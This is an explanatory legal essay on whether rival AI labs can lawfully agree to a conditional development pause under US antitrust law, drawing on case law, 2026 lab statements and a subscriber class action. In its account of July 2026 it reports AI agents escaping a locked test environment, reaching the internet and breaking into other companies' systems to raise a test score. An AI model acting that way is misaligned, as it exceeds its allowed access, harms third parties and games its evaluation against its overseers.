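# Making an AI Lab Pause Agreement Legal by Conditioning It on a Change in the Law or Government Approval

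## A joint stop by AI labs and the two conditions attached to it

A conditional pause agreement is a proposed pact in which competing artificial intelligence (AI) companies promise to stop or slow certain work, with the promises taking effect only after a stated event, such as the passage of a new law. Several of the companies that build the most capable systems, the "frontier labs", now accept that development may have to slow at some point so that safety research can catch up, and most of them add that no lab can usefully slow down alone. But a joint slowdown is an agreement among rivals to produce less, which antitrust law treats as one of the worst offences. If the labs sign a pact that binds nobody until the law permits it, they may be able to commit themselves without breaking the law in the meantime.

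Most of these labs are American or belong to American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI), so US law is the first obstacle.

### Why a lab wants its rivals to stop too

Suppose two labs of roughly equal strength are both uneasy about the models they are about to train. If both stop, neither loses ground or builds a dangerous model. If only one stops, the other, less worried lab takes its customers and builds the dangerous model anyway. Each lab does better commercially by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on even though both would prefer a joint stop. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and reporting such as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the labs in the summer of 2026.

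Anthropic has made the same argument about itself. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal scholar Felstead (2026) quotes an essay from the company's Anthropic Institute, according to which a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider public deliberation that the company thinks is missing. A slowdown that let the least careful developers catch up could also leave everyone less safe. Felstead also cites as evidence the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extinction risks, asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the dilemma, since no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

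That is probably only part of the explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. A lab head who believed this had no reason to stop, even if other labs stopped too.

Labs sometimes stop alone. OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026 after its AI agents broke out of a test environment. But a short stop for repairs barely sets a lab back against its rivals, and Amodei hopes for a longer delay, perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead cites in a longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to building artificial general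 intelligence first, and to help that rival instead. This commitment doesn't require any other lab's agreement, but it applies only when a rival is already close to succeeding.

### How "only if you do" becomes an agreement

The obvious remedy for the dilemma is a participation condition, under which each lab stops only if the other labs also sign and stop. No lab can then end up stopping alone. For the condition to work, the labs also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it, who decides, and how each lab checks that the others have stopped.

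Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A pause vague enough to escape the law would probably not hold.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides by itself to delay a model does not break it, however large the effect on the market. Two labs that promise each other the same delay have made a contract, even if they write nothing down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action, filed by consumers on 18 September 2026, that treats the public statements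 of lab executives as offer and acceptance.

Courts judge most agreements among competitors by the rule of reason. They look at the restraint, its history and the reasons for it, and weigh its harms and benefits to competition against each other. A few kinds of agreement fall under the per se rule, which makes them illegal whatever their reasons or effects. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists these as price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and restrictions on output, and traces the list to a 1940 Supreme Court case.

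A pause looks much like the last of these. If a court treated it as one, the labs could not defend themselves by showing that the pause had prevented a disaster, because the court would not hear the evidence. Under the rule of reason the court would hear their defense, but only benefits to competition count, and Felstead doubts that judges would accept safety as one. Holland & Knight note that wording matters a good deal. A pact to "collectively slow capability development" fares worse than a pact to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable, but the second pact does not include a pause.

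### Who can sue

The Justice Department enforces Section 1 through both civil and criminal cases. A criminal violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a company, and by a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Courts can exceed those fines when the gain or loss was larger. In practice, prosecutors reserve criminal charges for conduct that the per se rule covers, so the classification also matters to a lab's executives personally.

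The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency, can issue civil orders against the same agreements under its own statute. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, and most states have their own antitrust laws.

Customers, and in some cases competitors, can also sue. A plaintiff who wins collects three times the proven loss (treble damages) plus legal fees. If a court found that a pause had cost customers $1 billion, the judgment would be $3 billion. Any one of the labs could have to pay all of it, because each antitrust defendant is liable for the whole sum and cannot make the others contribute. Plaintiffs can join in class actions, so a case can be worth bringing even if each customer lost little.

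According to an earlier Lawfare piece from March 2026, labs hold back from cooperating on safety because they fear the Justice Department or the FTC. A friendly administration can restrain those two enforcers, but it can't restrain the states or private plaintiffs. In June, Felstead listed both among the things that would worry a lab's general counsel.

### The legality condition

In early 2025, participants in an online forum discussed a letter that AI labs might sign. One participant summarized it as a commitment by each lab to stop "if all other labs sign" and the US government approves the agreement. The second condition, "only if the law is changed or the government approves", is meant to make the agreement legal.

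The same participant had asked a former lawyer, not an antitrust specialist, whether such a letter could be legal, and relayed the answer with many warnings that he might be misremembering. By his account, a signed promise from an official not to enforce the antitrust laws is not enough, even if the official is the president, because the president may change his mind and a successor may enforce the law against what happened in the meantime. A change in the law would work, but it is hard to get through Congress. A letter conditional on such a change "seems ok".

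For the first point, the participant drew a comparison with TikTok. President Trump had said he would not enforce the law that kept the app out of Google's store, but Google was still keeping it out at the time, presumably for fear of a reversal. The participant also asked whether the government could promise three months' notice before changing its mind. The former lawyer thought such a promise would not hold up in court, though he could not recall a comparable case. Nobody in the exchange raised the simpler objection that a state or a customer could still sue even if the president never broke his word.

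Felstead, who does specialise in antitrust, takes a position close to the second and third points. He calls action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The fourth point has the least support, and the whole device depends on it. The argument for it is that no lab has to hold anything back until the event happens, and once it happens the law allows the pause. The argument against it is that Section 1 covers the agreement itself, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone carried it out. A court would therefore ask what the labs committed to on the day they signed, and would closely examine any lab that slowed down before the condition was met.

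A letter needs both conditions. If it has only the participation condition, it is an ordinary agreement to limit output whose starting date depends on rivals. If it has only the legality condition, it obliges a lab to stop once stopping is legal, even if its competitors carry on, and few labs would sign that. The phrase "the US government approves" is also risky. If a friendly statement from the White House counts as approval, the duty to stop begins while the legal risk remains. The condition protects the signatories only if the event that triggers it also removes their liability.

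Nobody in the exchange expected signatures soon. One participant agreed that neither the US government nor OpenAI was likely to sign, but saw some value in the letter because it would publicly record the signatories' view that a joint stop was safer than a race.

### How the idea reached the labs in 2026

On 4 June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It did so in the Anthropic Institute essay that Felstead quotes. The essay was about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic did not think that AI had reached that point, but it disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. It expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and outsiders could check that they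 had. This was a participation condition, and Anthropic did not add a legality condition. In an article on 29 June, Felstead objected that, under current law, Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a deal.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to raise their score on a security test. On 28 July staff at the leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". ("Pacing" is the 2026 word for slowing development without halting it.) More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to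 build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not ask any lab to slow down yet. Axios reports that they said no lab could act alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. As a first step, Anthropic alone would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The second step was for labs in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of the second step were "legally challenging, and will require government support". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within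 hours.

That essay brought a version of the legality condition into the labs' own proposals. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, which reports the FTC's cool response. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile opinion column, quotes a milder sentence in which he says it would be helpful for the government "to mediate or at least enable these discussions".

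Both sentences are about talking, and a waiver for conversations would let the labs work out a joint limit but might not let them keep to it. The word "waiver" also doesn't specify who would issue it, and no official has a general power to waive Section 1 for every possible plaintiff.

### The routes to a lawful pause

Congress can either order each lab to stop (a mandate) or exempt an agreement among the labs from the antitrust laws. Felstead says that obeying a mandate is plainly not a conspiracy. Some existing statutes let an official approve an agreement. For example, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act eases the rules for joint research ventures, but Holland & Knight find that it gives only partial protection. State legislatures have some power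 too. The Sling, a site on competition policy, gives the example of a proposed New York council through which nail salons could set wages together, which is normally an antitrust violation. Enforcers can also give assurances, such as the Justice Department's business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan.

| Route | Who acts | Whose lawsuits it stops |
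|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Congress and the president | Nearly everyone's, for the stop that the statute orders |
| Exemption | Congress and the president | Federal and private suits within its terms; suits under state law only if the statute overrides state law |
| Formal approval | An official whom a statute empowers, such as the president under section 708 | Those the statute covers; section 708 gives a defence against federal, state and private antitrust suits |
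| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The labs, by filing with the Justice Department and the FTC | Nobody's; for ventures it covers, it secures the rule of reason and cuts treble damages to single |
| State action immunity | A US state that clearly authorises the restraint and actively supervises it | Suits under federal antitrust law, whoever brings them; other states' laws still apply |
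| Business review letter | The Justice Department | Its own, for as long as its intention lasts |
| Other non-enforcement promise | The president, the Justice Department or the FTC | Those of the agencies that keep the promise |

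## Why a pause agreement without a legal condition is exposed

Anyone who sues over a pause letter that lacks the legality condition must first prove that the labs agreed. Some supporters of a pause have therefore looked for ways the labs could stop at the same time without an agreement.

### Stopping together without agreeing

A lab that stops for its own reasons is legally safe. When OpenAI paused training in July 2026, it also slowed its wider development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight. Customers may have got Astra later as a result, but OpenAI had made no promise to anyone.

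OpenAI's charter is harder to classify because its clause on safety-minded rivals makes two commitments. Felstead argues that if OpenAI only promised to stop competing with such a rival, that would be its own decision. But the clause also commits OpenAI to help the rival, on terms to be settled in "case-by-case agreements". The rival would presumably have to consent, and the two firms would then have an agreement under which one stops competing. Felstead adds that the charter never defines the rivals it covers, so the clause may never take effect.

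Suppose a second lab sees OpenAI stop and decides to stop as well. In *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about cigarette prices, the Supreme Court described how a few large firms can arrive at high prices merely by watching each other, and called the process "not in itself unlawful". A pause that spread this way, with each lab reading the others' announcements and deciding for itself, ought to get the same treatment. *Twombly* (2007) also helps the labs. Consumers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories, and cited one chief executive's remark to a newspaper that entering a neighbour's territory might make quick money but wouldn't be right. The Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory.

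Courts don't require a signed document to find an agreement. They will infer one from parallel conduct if other facts support it, such as that the conduct would have made no business sense for a firm acting alone. A pause fits that description rather well, since the labs themselves keep saying that no lab can realistically slow down by itself. A lab could answer that it had its own reason to pause, such as a failed safety test or fear of liability, and OpenAI had an obvious one in July. A rival that stopped a week later, without an incident of its own, would find its decision harder to explain.

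Watching rivals also works better for prices than for training runs. Anyone can look up what a competitor charges, but outsiders can't easily see what it is training, which is why Anthropic wanted proof that the other labs had stopped. Getting that proof requires inspectors, shared records or calls between the labs, all of which go beyond watching.

*Interstate Circuit* (1939) shows that a court may find a conspiracy without evidence that the competitors spoke to each other about it. The manager of a dominant Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He demanded that they make smaller cinemas charge at least 25 cents for evening showings of major films and stop showing those films in double bills. The distributors largely complied. Each knew that the others had the letter, and each risked losing business if it went along alone. The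 Supreme Court found a conspiracy because the distributors took part "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

A chief executive's essay asking all the leading labs to slow down is uncomfortably similar to the cinema manager's letter to distributors. But the manager set out exact terms and had the power to punish distributors who refused. If an essay proposes only a general direction, a court has less evidence of exactly what the other labs joined.

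### Offers that nobody accepts

Anthropic said in June that it expected to pause if its rivals did. Taken alone, that statement is an offer, and Section 1 does not cover an offer that nobody accepts. The FTC can still act, because its own statute bans "unfair methods of competition" and the agency has long treated an invitation to collude as one.

The FTC has brought cases over public statements. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, told analysts on an earnings call that the company would stop chasing its only rival's customers and raise prices, but would return to a price war if the rival didn't respond in kind. The FTC charged Valassis with inviting collusion, and the company settled in 2006. An earlier case, which the cardboard maker Stone Container settled in 1998, is closer to a pause because it involved output. The company had let its competitors know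 that it was idling mills and buying up their spare stock to support a price rise.

Both companies wanted higher prices, and neither was taking part in a public debate about danger. Anthropic addressed its essay to governments and the public as much as to rivals, and gave no dates or quantities. An FTC case against the essay alone would be weak. The remedy would also be mild, since in these cases the FTC usually just orders the company not to repeat the conduct, and customers can't sue under the FTC's statute. The larger risk is that a competitor accepts the proposal.

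At that point the parties argue over whether the exchange was definite enough. Since *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), courts have looked for a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Some plaintiffs fail this test. Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* reports a ruling against publishers who said that Google had agreed to send them readers in return for their content. They had described no negotiation, and the judge wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement". But that case concerned a company and its suppliers, and judges are quicker to suspect competitors who discuss how much to produce.

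Labs that sign a pause letter can't argue that they never made an agreement, even if none of them ever pauses. Making the pause conditional on the other labs joining doesn't help, because rivals who restrict output nearly always do so on the understanding that the others will too.

### How a court would classify the pause

Felstead tests the law against the most developed pause proposal, which the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. It has five steps:

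1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when a model meets set safety thresholds.

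Alaga and Schuett describe four ways of putting the scheme into effect, and the legal risk differs a good deal between them.

| Version | What the labs commit to | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs to commission tests, notify each other of failures and pause | Considerable risk; a court may apply the per se rule |
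| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one outside auditor, who tells every lab when to pause | More defensible, but still works like a joint limit on output |
| Pausing requirements | Nothing to each other; a law or regulation orders the pause | No antitrust violation |

The two versions with the least legal risk are the one that Anthropic thinks would achieve little and the one that needs new legislation. For the versions in between, a plaintiff could use the steps of the scheme as evidence. The notice in step 3 is a message from one competitor that leads another to withdraw a product. The thresholds in step 5 are a joint decision about when products may return to the market. The plaintiff's lawyers will ask for any good records the labs keep. The ban on publishing related research may be sensible when the research explains how to build something dangerous, but it adds a second restraint.

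Having each lab sign with a mutual auditor instead of with the other labs may not avoid this problem, because courts can treat separate agreements as one agreement among competitors. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded leading toy makers, one by one, to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and assured each that its competitors were doing the same. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the toy makers had in effect agreed with each other. An auditor is a more respectable intermediary than a retailer protecting its own sales, but each lab would still sign because it expects the others to be bound, and one lab's failed test would shut down work at another.

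Felstead sees a better argument in the auditor's independence. If the tests are objective and leave no room for discretion, the labs could compare themselves to industries in which competitors must cooperate for the product to exist, such as sport, where teams have to agree on the rules. For this reason, the Supreme Court declined in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) to apply the per se rule to a college sports association that limited how many football games its members could televise, but it still struck the limits down under the rule of reason. The labs would also have to explain why AI models can't exist without a joint pause, when several companies already sell them. Their best answer is probably that customers won't trust powerful AI agents with serious work unless someone can stop the whole industry after a failed test, and they would need evidence for that.

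The labs could also argue that judges have too little experience with safety pauses to condemn them without examining their effects. Courts sometimes set the per se rule aside for this reason. But the Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), where doctors had agreed on maximum fees, and refused to justify the rule again for each new industry. That case involved price fixing, though, and a pause that follows a failed test is further from anything courts have ruled on.

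The content of the pact may matter as much as its form. Amodei's essay, as Holland & Knight summarise it, includes capability checkpoints, which require a model that shows a specified dangerous ability to pass specified safety tests before work on it continues. It also raises the possibility of limits on computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. A checkpoint resembles a product safety standard, and a lab that solves the safety problem quickly can move ahead of its competitors. A shared cap on computing power is closer to a production quota, since no lab can get past it by doing better work. A pact that also set a minimum price for the safest models, to pay for safety research, would add plain price fixing.

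Lawyers for business clients are cautious even about the milder test, the rule of reason. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), a Spanish-language commentary, reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers it a fragile basis for a slowdown pact, because an agreement among rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. The firm thinks joint safety testing and sharing information about threats are lawful, and some former enforcers agree.

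### Whether safety counts

The main obstacle to a safety defence under the rule of reason is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price, so clients had to choose an engineer before discussing fees. The society argued that this rule protected safety, because an engineer who won a job with a low bid might cut corners and a bridge might collapse.

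The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It held that courts may not consider the claim, whether or not the society could prove the danger, because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, in safety as well as price. The Court wrote that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Anyone who believes that competition is harmful in a particular industry has to take the matter to Congress.

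Felstead suggests in the labs' defense that frontier AI may differ in kind, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. A court might therefore look more favorably on a pause triggered by a failed test and monitored by outsiders.

Scale distinguishes the labs' case from the engineers' better than harm to outsiders does, since people who drive over a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either. The 1978 ruling rests on the assumption that customers who are free to choose will, over time, choose safer work. After one bridge collapses, clients can avoid the firm that built it. Customers can't correct the market this way after a catastrophe that affects everyone, and before it happens each has little reason to pay extra for other people's safety. Economists would recognise this as an ordinary market failure. But the Court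 ruled out any inquiry into whether competition is harmful, so a judge who followed the precedent faithfully could accept all of the labs' argument and still tell them to go to Congress.

A few courts have been more flexible. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court considered an agreement among leading universities to offer the same student the same financial aid. It told the trial judge to give proper weight to the universities' claim that the agreement let them admit poorer students. The court could connect this claim to competition because the agreement arguably gave students a wider choice of universities. The labs would have to make a similar connection, for instance by arguing that a pause eventually leads to more reliable products and more customers, though this argument leaves out the main reason anyone wants a pause.

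In the closest historical case to a pause, slowing down made the public less safe. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back competition in developing and installing pollution controls for cars. The companies shared patents without royalties, which removed the reward for getting ahead, and agreed to fit new devices only on a common date. They settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from jointly restraining research on the devices and made them license their existing patents free of charge. States, cities and farmers also sued, with little success.

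No court ruled on whether the carmakers had broken the law, so the decree binds nobody else. But it shows that the government was prepared to treat an agreement about the pace of research as a Section 1 violation, even with no agreed price. The labs can fairly say that they would be delaying a hazard, whereas the carmakers delayed a remedy. In AI, though, hazard and remedy are harder to separate, because researchers learn to control stronger models partly by studying them. A plaintiff would argue that the next model might have been safer.

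### The class action of September 2026

Four subscribers brought these questions to court on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States.

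The plaintiffs say that the agreement was largely made in public on 12 September, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. According to Legal 500, Musk shared the essay about an hour after it appeared, writing "Dario is right". The plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July staff statement, which mentioned competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". That line gives them evidence of a motive, since it amounts to an admission that slowing down makes commercial sense only if everyone does it.

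The exchange is weak evidence of a contract. Musk's "Dario is right" is an opinion, and he didn't say which model SpaceXAI would delay or for how long. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, which is an odd thing to put in an offer meant to bind immediately. The July statement was a request to the US government. Altman's reply is more useful to the plaintiffs because he wrote that OpenAI saw no need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work on public confidence in safety. He may have meant work that each company would do by itself, but a judge who allowed the case to proceed would let the plaintiffs look for private messages showing what he meant.

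The plaintiffs' argument on the merits closely follows *Professional Engineers*. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues from safety, saying that AI could escape human control and kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" among the most powerful companies govern its safety.

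The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves on restraint. They accept that a company may lawfully slow down by its own decision, and that companies may lawfully ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Huamani adds that they don't object to the companies asking for an antitrust exemption either.

The subscribers allege that a slowdown would make their paid subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition. This harm may be the hardest part of their case to prove. The government can punish an agreement that nobody carried out, but a private plaintiff seeking damages must show an actual loss. The subscribers would need to identify an improvement that the agreement delayed and put a price on it.

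Suppose ten million people subscribe to the labs' services, the labs pause for six months, and the jury in an antitrust suit accepts that each subscription would have been worth $2 a month more without the pause. The subscribers' loss is 10 million × $2 × 6, or $120 million, and trebling raises it to $360 million before legal fees. If one lab settles early for $30 million, the court subtracts that sum after trebling, so the others still owe $330 million. The plaintiffs can collect all of it from any one of them, even a lab with a tenth of the subscribers, whose own customers lost $12 million.

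The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to split off from the case and invoked arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). The judge then refused SpaceXAI's request (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026), so the company remains a defendant alongside the other three.

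That ruling is a poor guide to the outcome. ChatGPT users brought a separate suit against Microsoft over a deal that tied OpenAI to Microsoft's cloud computing. A California federal judge also refused to send those claims to arbitration, but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. As of 19 November, the court in the slowdown case had not decided whether the companies had made an unlawful agreement.

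## What the parties may do between signing and the condition being met

If the labs sign a letter with a legality condition and then keep training models as before, signing is the only thing they have done together, so its legality depends on what they promised. No antitrust lawyer appears to have published an opinion on this exact arrangement. The closest thing is the former lawyer's remark, relayed in the 2025 forum discussion, that such a letter "seems ok". The argument that the letter is legal has to come from two related areas of law, criminal conspiracy and mergers.

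### Why a signature can be enough

Under the general federal conspiracy statute, people who plot a crime commit no offence until one of them takes a step to carry it out. Section 1 of the Sherman Act has no such requirement. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), executives of a turpentine company objected that their indictment described a scheme to ruin competitors but no act that carried it out. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, replied that the Act does not require "any act other than the act of conspiring". The Court reversed the convictions for a different reason, an error in the jury instructions. A federal appeals court in New York quoted the rule from *Nash* in 2023, in a case about the platinum and palladium markets.

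So the labs have to argue that what they promised isn't a restraint that Section 1 forbids.

In the same opinion, Holmes read earlier cases to mean that the Act covers only agreements that unduly restrict competition because of their intent or "the inherent nature of the contemplated acts". That gives the labs some room to agree in advance, because they contemplate pausing only after Congress has permitted it. Similarly, two grocers in a state that bans Sunday trading might agree to open a shop together on Sundays if the legislature repeals the ban. It would be odd to charge them with conspiring to break the Sunday law, because they plan to trade only once it is legal.

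### Which conditions excuse

Section 2.02(6) of the *Model Penal Code*, a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures to adopt, treats a conditional purpose the same as an unconditional one "unless the condition negatives the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the law in question.

Hawaii adopted the rule, and the commentary to *Conditional intent* (1972) in the Hawaii Revised Statutes gives an example of a condition that doesn't excuse and one that does. A burglar who means to steal only if the building is empty is still a burglar, because stealing from an empty building is still theft. A person accused of attempted rape who intended intercourse only if the other person consented did not have the required intent, because consent removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. The commentary adds that excusing conditions "will not be many".

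A change in the law looks like one of the few conditions that could make a pause agreement legal. But the federal cases on conditional agreements don't settle this, because in each of them the plan would have been just as criminal once the condition was met.

In the First Circuit case *United States v. Anello* (1985), a defendant named Root had inspected a stock of smuggled marijuana and complained that it smelled musty. He argued that he had never agreed to buy any. Judge Stephen Breyer held that a jury could find he had agreed to buy if the quality was good enough, and that such an agreement counts as a conspiracy at least when the buyer thinks the condition will probably be met. The same court applied similar reasoning in *United States v. Dworken* (1988) to buyers who had haggled over a drug deal that fell through. The jury had acquitted everyone of conspiracy, but the court held the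 buyers liable for attempt because they "reasonably believed that the conditions would obtain".

Other courts give less weight to how likely the condition is to be met. In *United States v. Podolsky* (1986), a Seventh Circuit case, a Chicago fireman had agreed to burn down a building for money, provided that nobody was inside. Judge Richard Posner observed that every conspiracy is conditional to some extent. He doubted that courts needed to ask how likely the condition was, because the general conspiracy statute already requires an act as well as an agreement. But he accepted that a promise is "a mere rhetorical flourish" if its condition is known to be impossible.

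Section 1 requires no act, so Posner's reason for dropping the likelihood test doesn't apply to it. Anello's case was closer to antitrust in this respect, because the Supreme Court later held, relying partly on *Nash*, that the drug conspiracy statute doesn't require an act either. But the likelihood test would be awkward for the labs, because a lab that signs expecting Congress to act has made a real agreement. A lab may be safe if it signs certain that Congress never will, but its signature is then of little use to anyone.

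The Model Penal Code exception matters so much here because it doesn't depend on how likely the condition is to be met. Applying it to antitrust raises three difficulties.

The Model Penal Code isn't federal law. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacking case, the Supreme Court majority cited section 2.02(6) with approval and held that a robber who would shoot only if the driver resisted still intended to shoot. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that federal criminal law, unlike the codes of Delaware, Hawaii and Pennsylvania, has no general section on conditional intent. So a federal judge may apply the code's exception but doesn't have to.

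The exception also concerns purpose, which matters more in some antitrust cases than in others. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court required proof of intent for a criminal conviction but noted that a civil plaintiff can win by proving either an unlawful purpose or an anticompetitive effect. The exception may therefore help an executive facing prison more than a company sued by its customers. In a customer suit, the labs' best evidence is that nothing changed after they signed.

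Whether the condition removes the "harm or evil" depends on what that harm is. An economist would say that customers lose just as much from a pause that Congress has exempted as from an illegal one, so the condition removes only the penalty. The labs can answer with *Professional Engineers*, the 1978 case in which the Supreme Court told an industry worried about competition to take its concerns to Congress. If Congress decides where competition should apply, then a pause it has exempted is no longer an evil that Section 1 seeks to prevent. This seems the better argument, and it would probably persuade a court if the condition is an actual statute.

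The legal argument for a conditional pause is much weaker if the condition is an official's promise not to sue. Judge Frank Coffin, in his *Dworken* opinion, gave the example of bank robbers who will go ahead only if there are no police in the area. The absence of police wouldn't make the robbery lawful. A pause that waits for a friendly attorney general has a similar structure, even if the labs have far better motives.

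### Why a participation condition doesn't help

A promise to stop only if the others sign fails the same test. A restriction on output harms customers most when every important supplier joins it, so meeting the participation condition makes the harm worse.

In *Podolsky*, Posner distinguished a condition on carrying out a plan from a condition on agreeing to it, and held that in the second case there is no conspiracy until the condition is met. If a letter provides that nobody has agreed to anything until all the named labs have signed, then four signatures out of five may amount to four open offers, but that protection ends when the fifth lab signs.

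In *People v Washington* (2007), the New York Court of Appeals treated conditions that both sides had accepted as terms of their agreement. A prisoner at Rikers Island had arranged to have a rival killed, but only after he got out of jail and could raise the money. The court distinguished an earlier federal case in which a drug dealer had insisted on conditions that the buyers refused, so the two sides never agreed. Labs that have all signed the same participation condition have likewise made an agreement, with the condition as one of its terms.

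Posner's distinction also suggests a more cautious letter, in which the labs promise only to meet and negotiate a pause within, say, 30 days of an exemption becoming law. He held that an agreement to negotiate a crime is not an agreement to commit it, so this letter would be safer than a signed pause. It would also commit the labs to much less, since any of them could attend the meeting and refuse every proposal.

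### What merger contracts show

Companies routinely sign deals that they can't complete until the government has had time to review them. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the parties to a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait before completing it, usually for 30 days, or longer if the agencies want more documents. Two competitors that sign a merger contract have agreed to stop competing with each other permanently, but nobody treats signing it as a crime.

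The merger comparison is encouraging for the labs, but it is weaker than it looks. Courts judge mergers by their likely effects, so mergers were never per se illegal. Clearance also doesn't prevent a later challenge, since the statute lets the agencies sue over a merger even after the waiting period has run out. Merging companies can accept that risk, but labs can't accept it for a pause letter.

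The limits on what merging companies may do between signing and closing do carry over. On 26 July 2021 Verdun Oil agreed to buy a rival producer, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. According to the Justice Department's *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty*, EP then let Verdun and its sister company XCL take control of important parts of its daily business before the waiting period was over. EP also halted its planned drilling while oil was scarce and petrol prices were rising fast. Part of the problem was in the contract. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty From 2021 Deal* reports that Verdun and XCL used consent rights in the merger agreement and coordinated sales and strategic planning with EP. Demetriou's *FTC secures record USD5.68 million gun-jumping penalty* explains that the FTC also objected to the buyers' access to sensitive information.

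The companies settled in January 2025 for about $5.68 million, then a record for gun-jumping. Gibson Dunn (2025) notes that EP, the seller, paid half, so the buyers did not bear the penalty for the early takeover alone. The FTC counted 94 days of violation. At the maximum of $51,744 a day given in McCarter & English's *FTC Imposes Record $5.6M Gun Jumping Fine*, each violator could have owed about $4.9 million, well above what each side paid.

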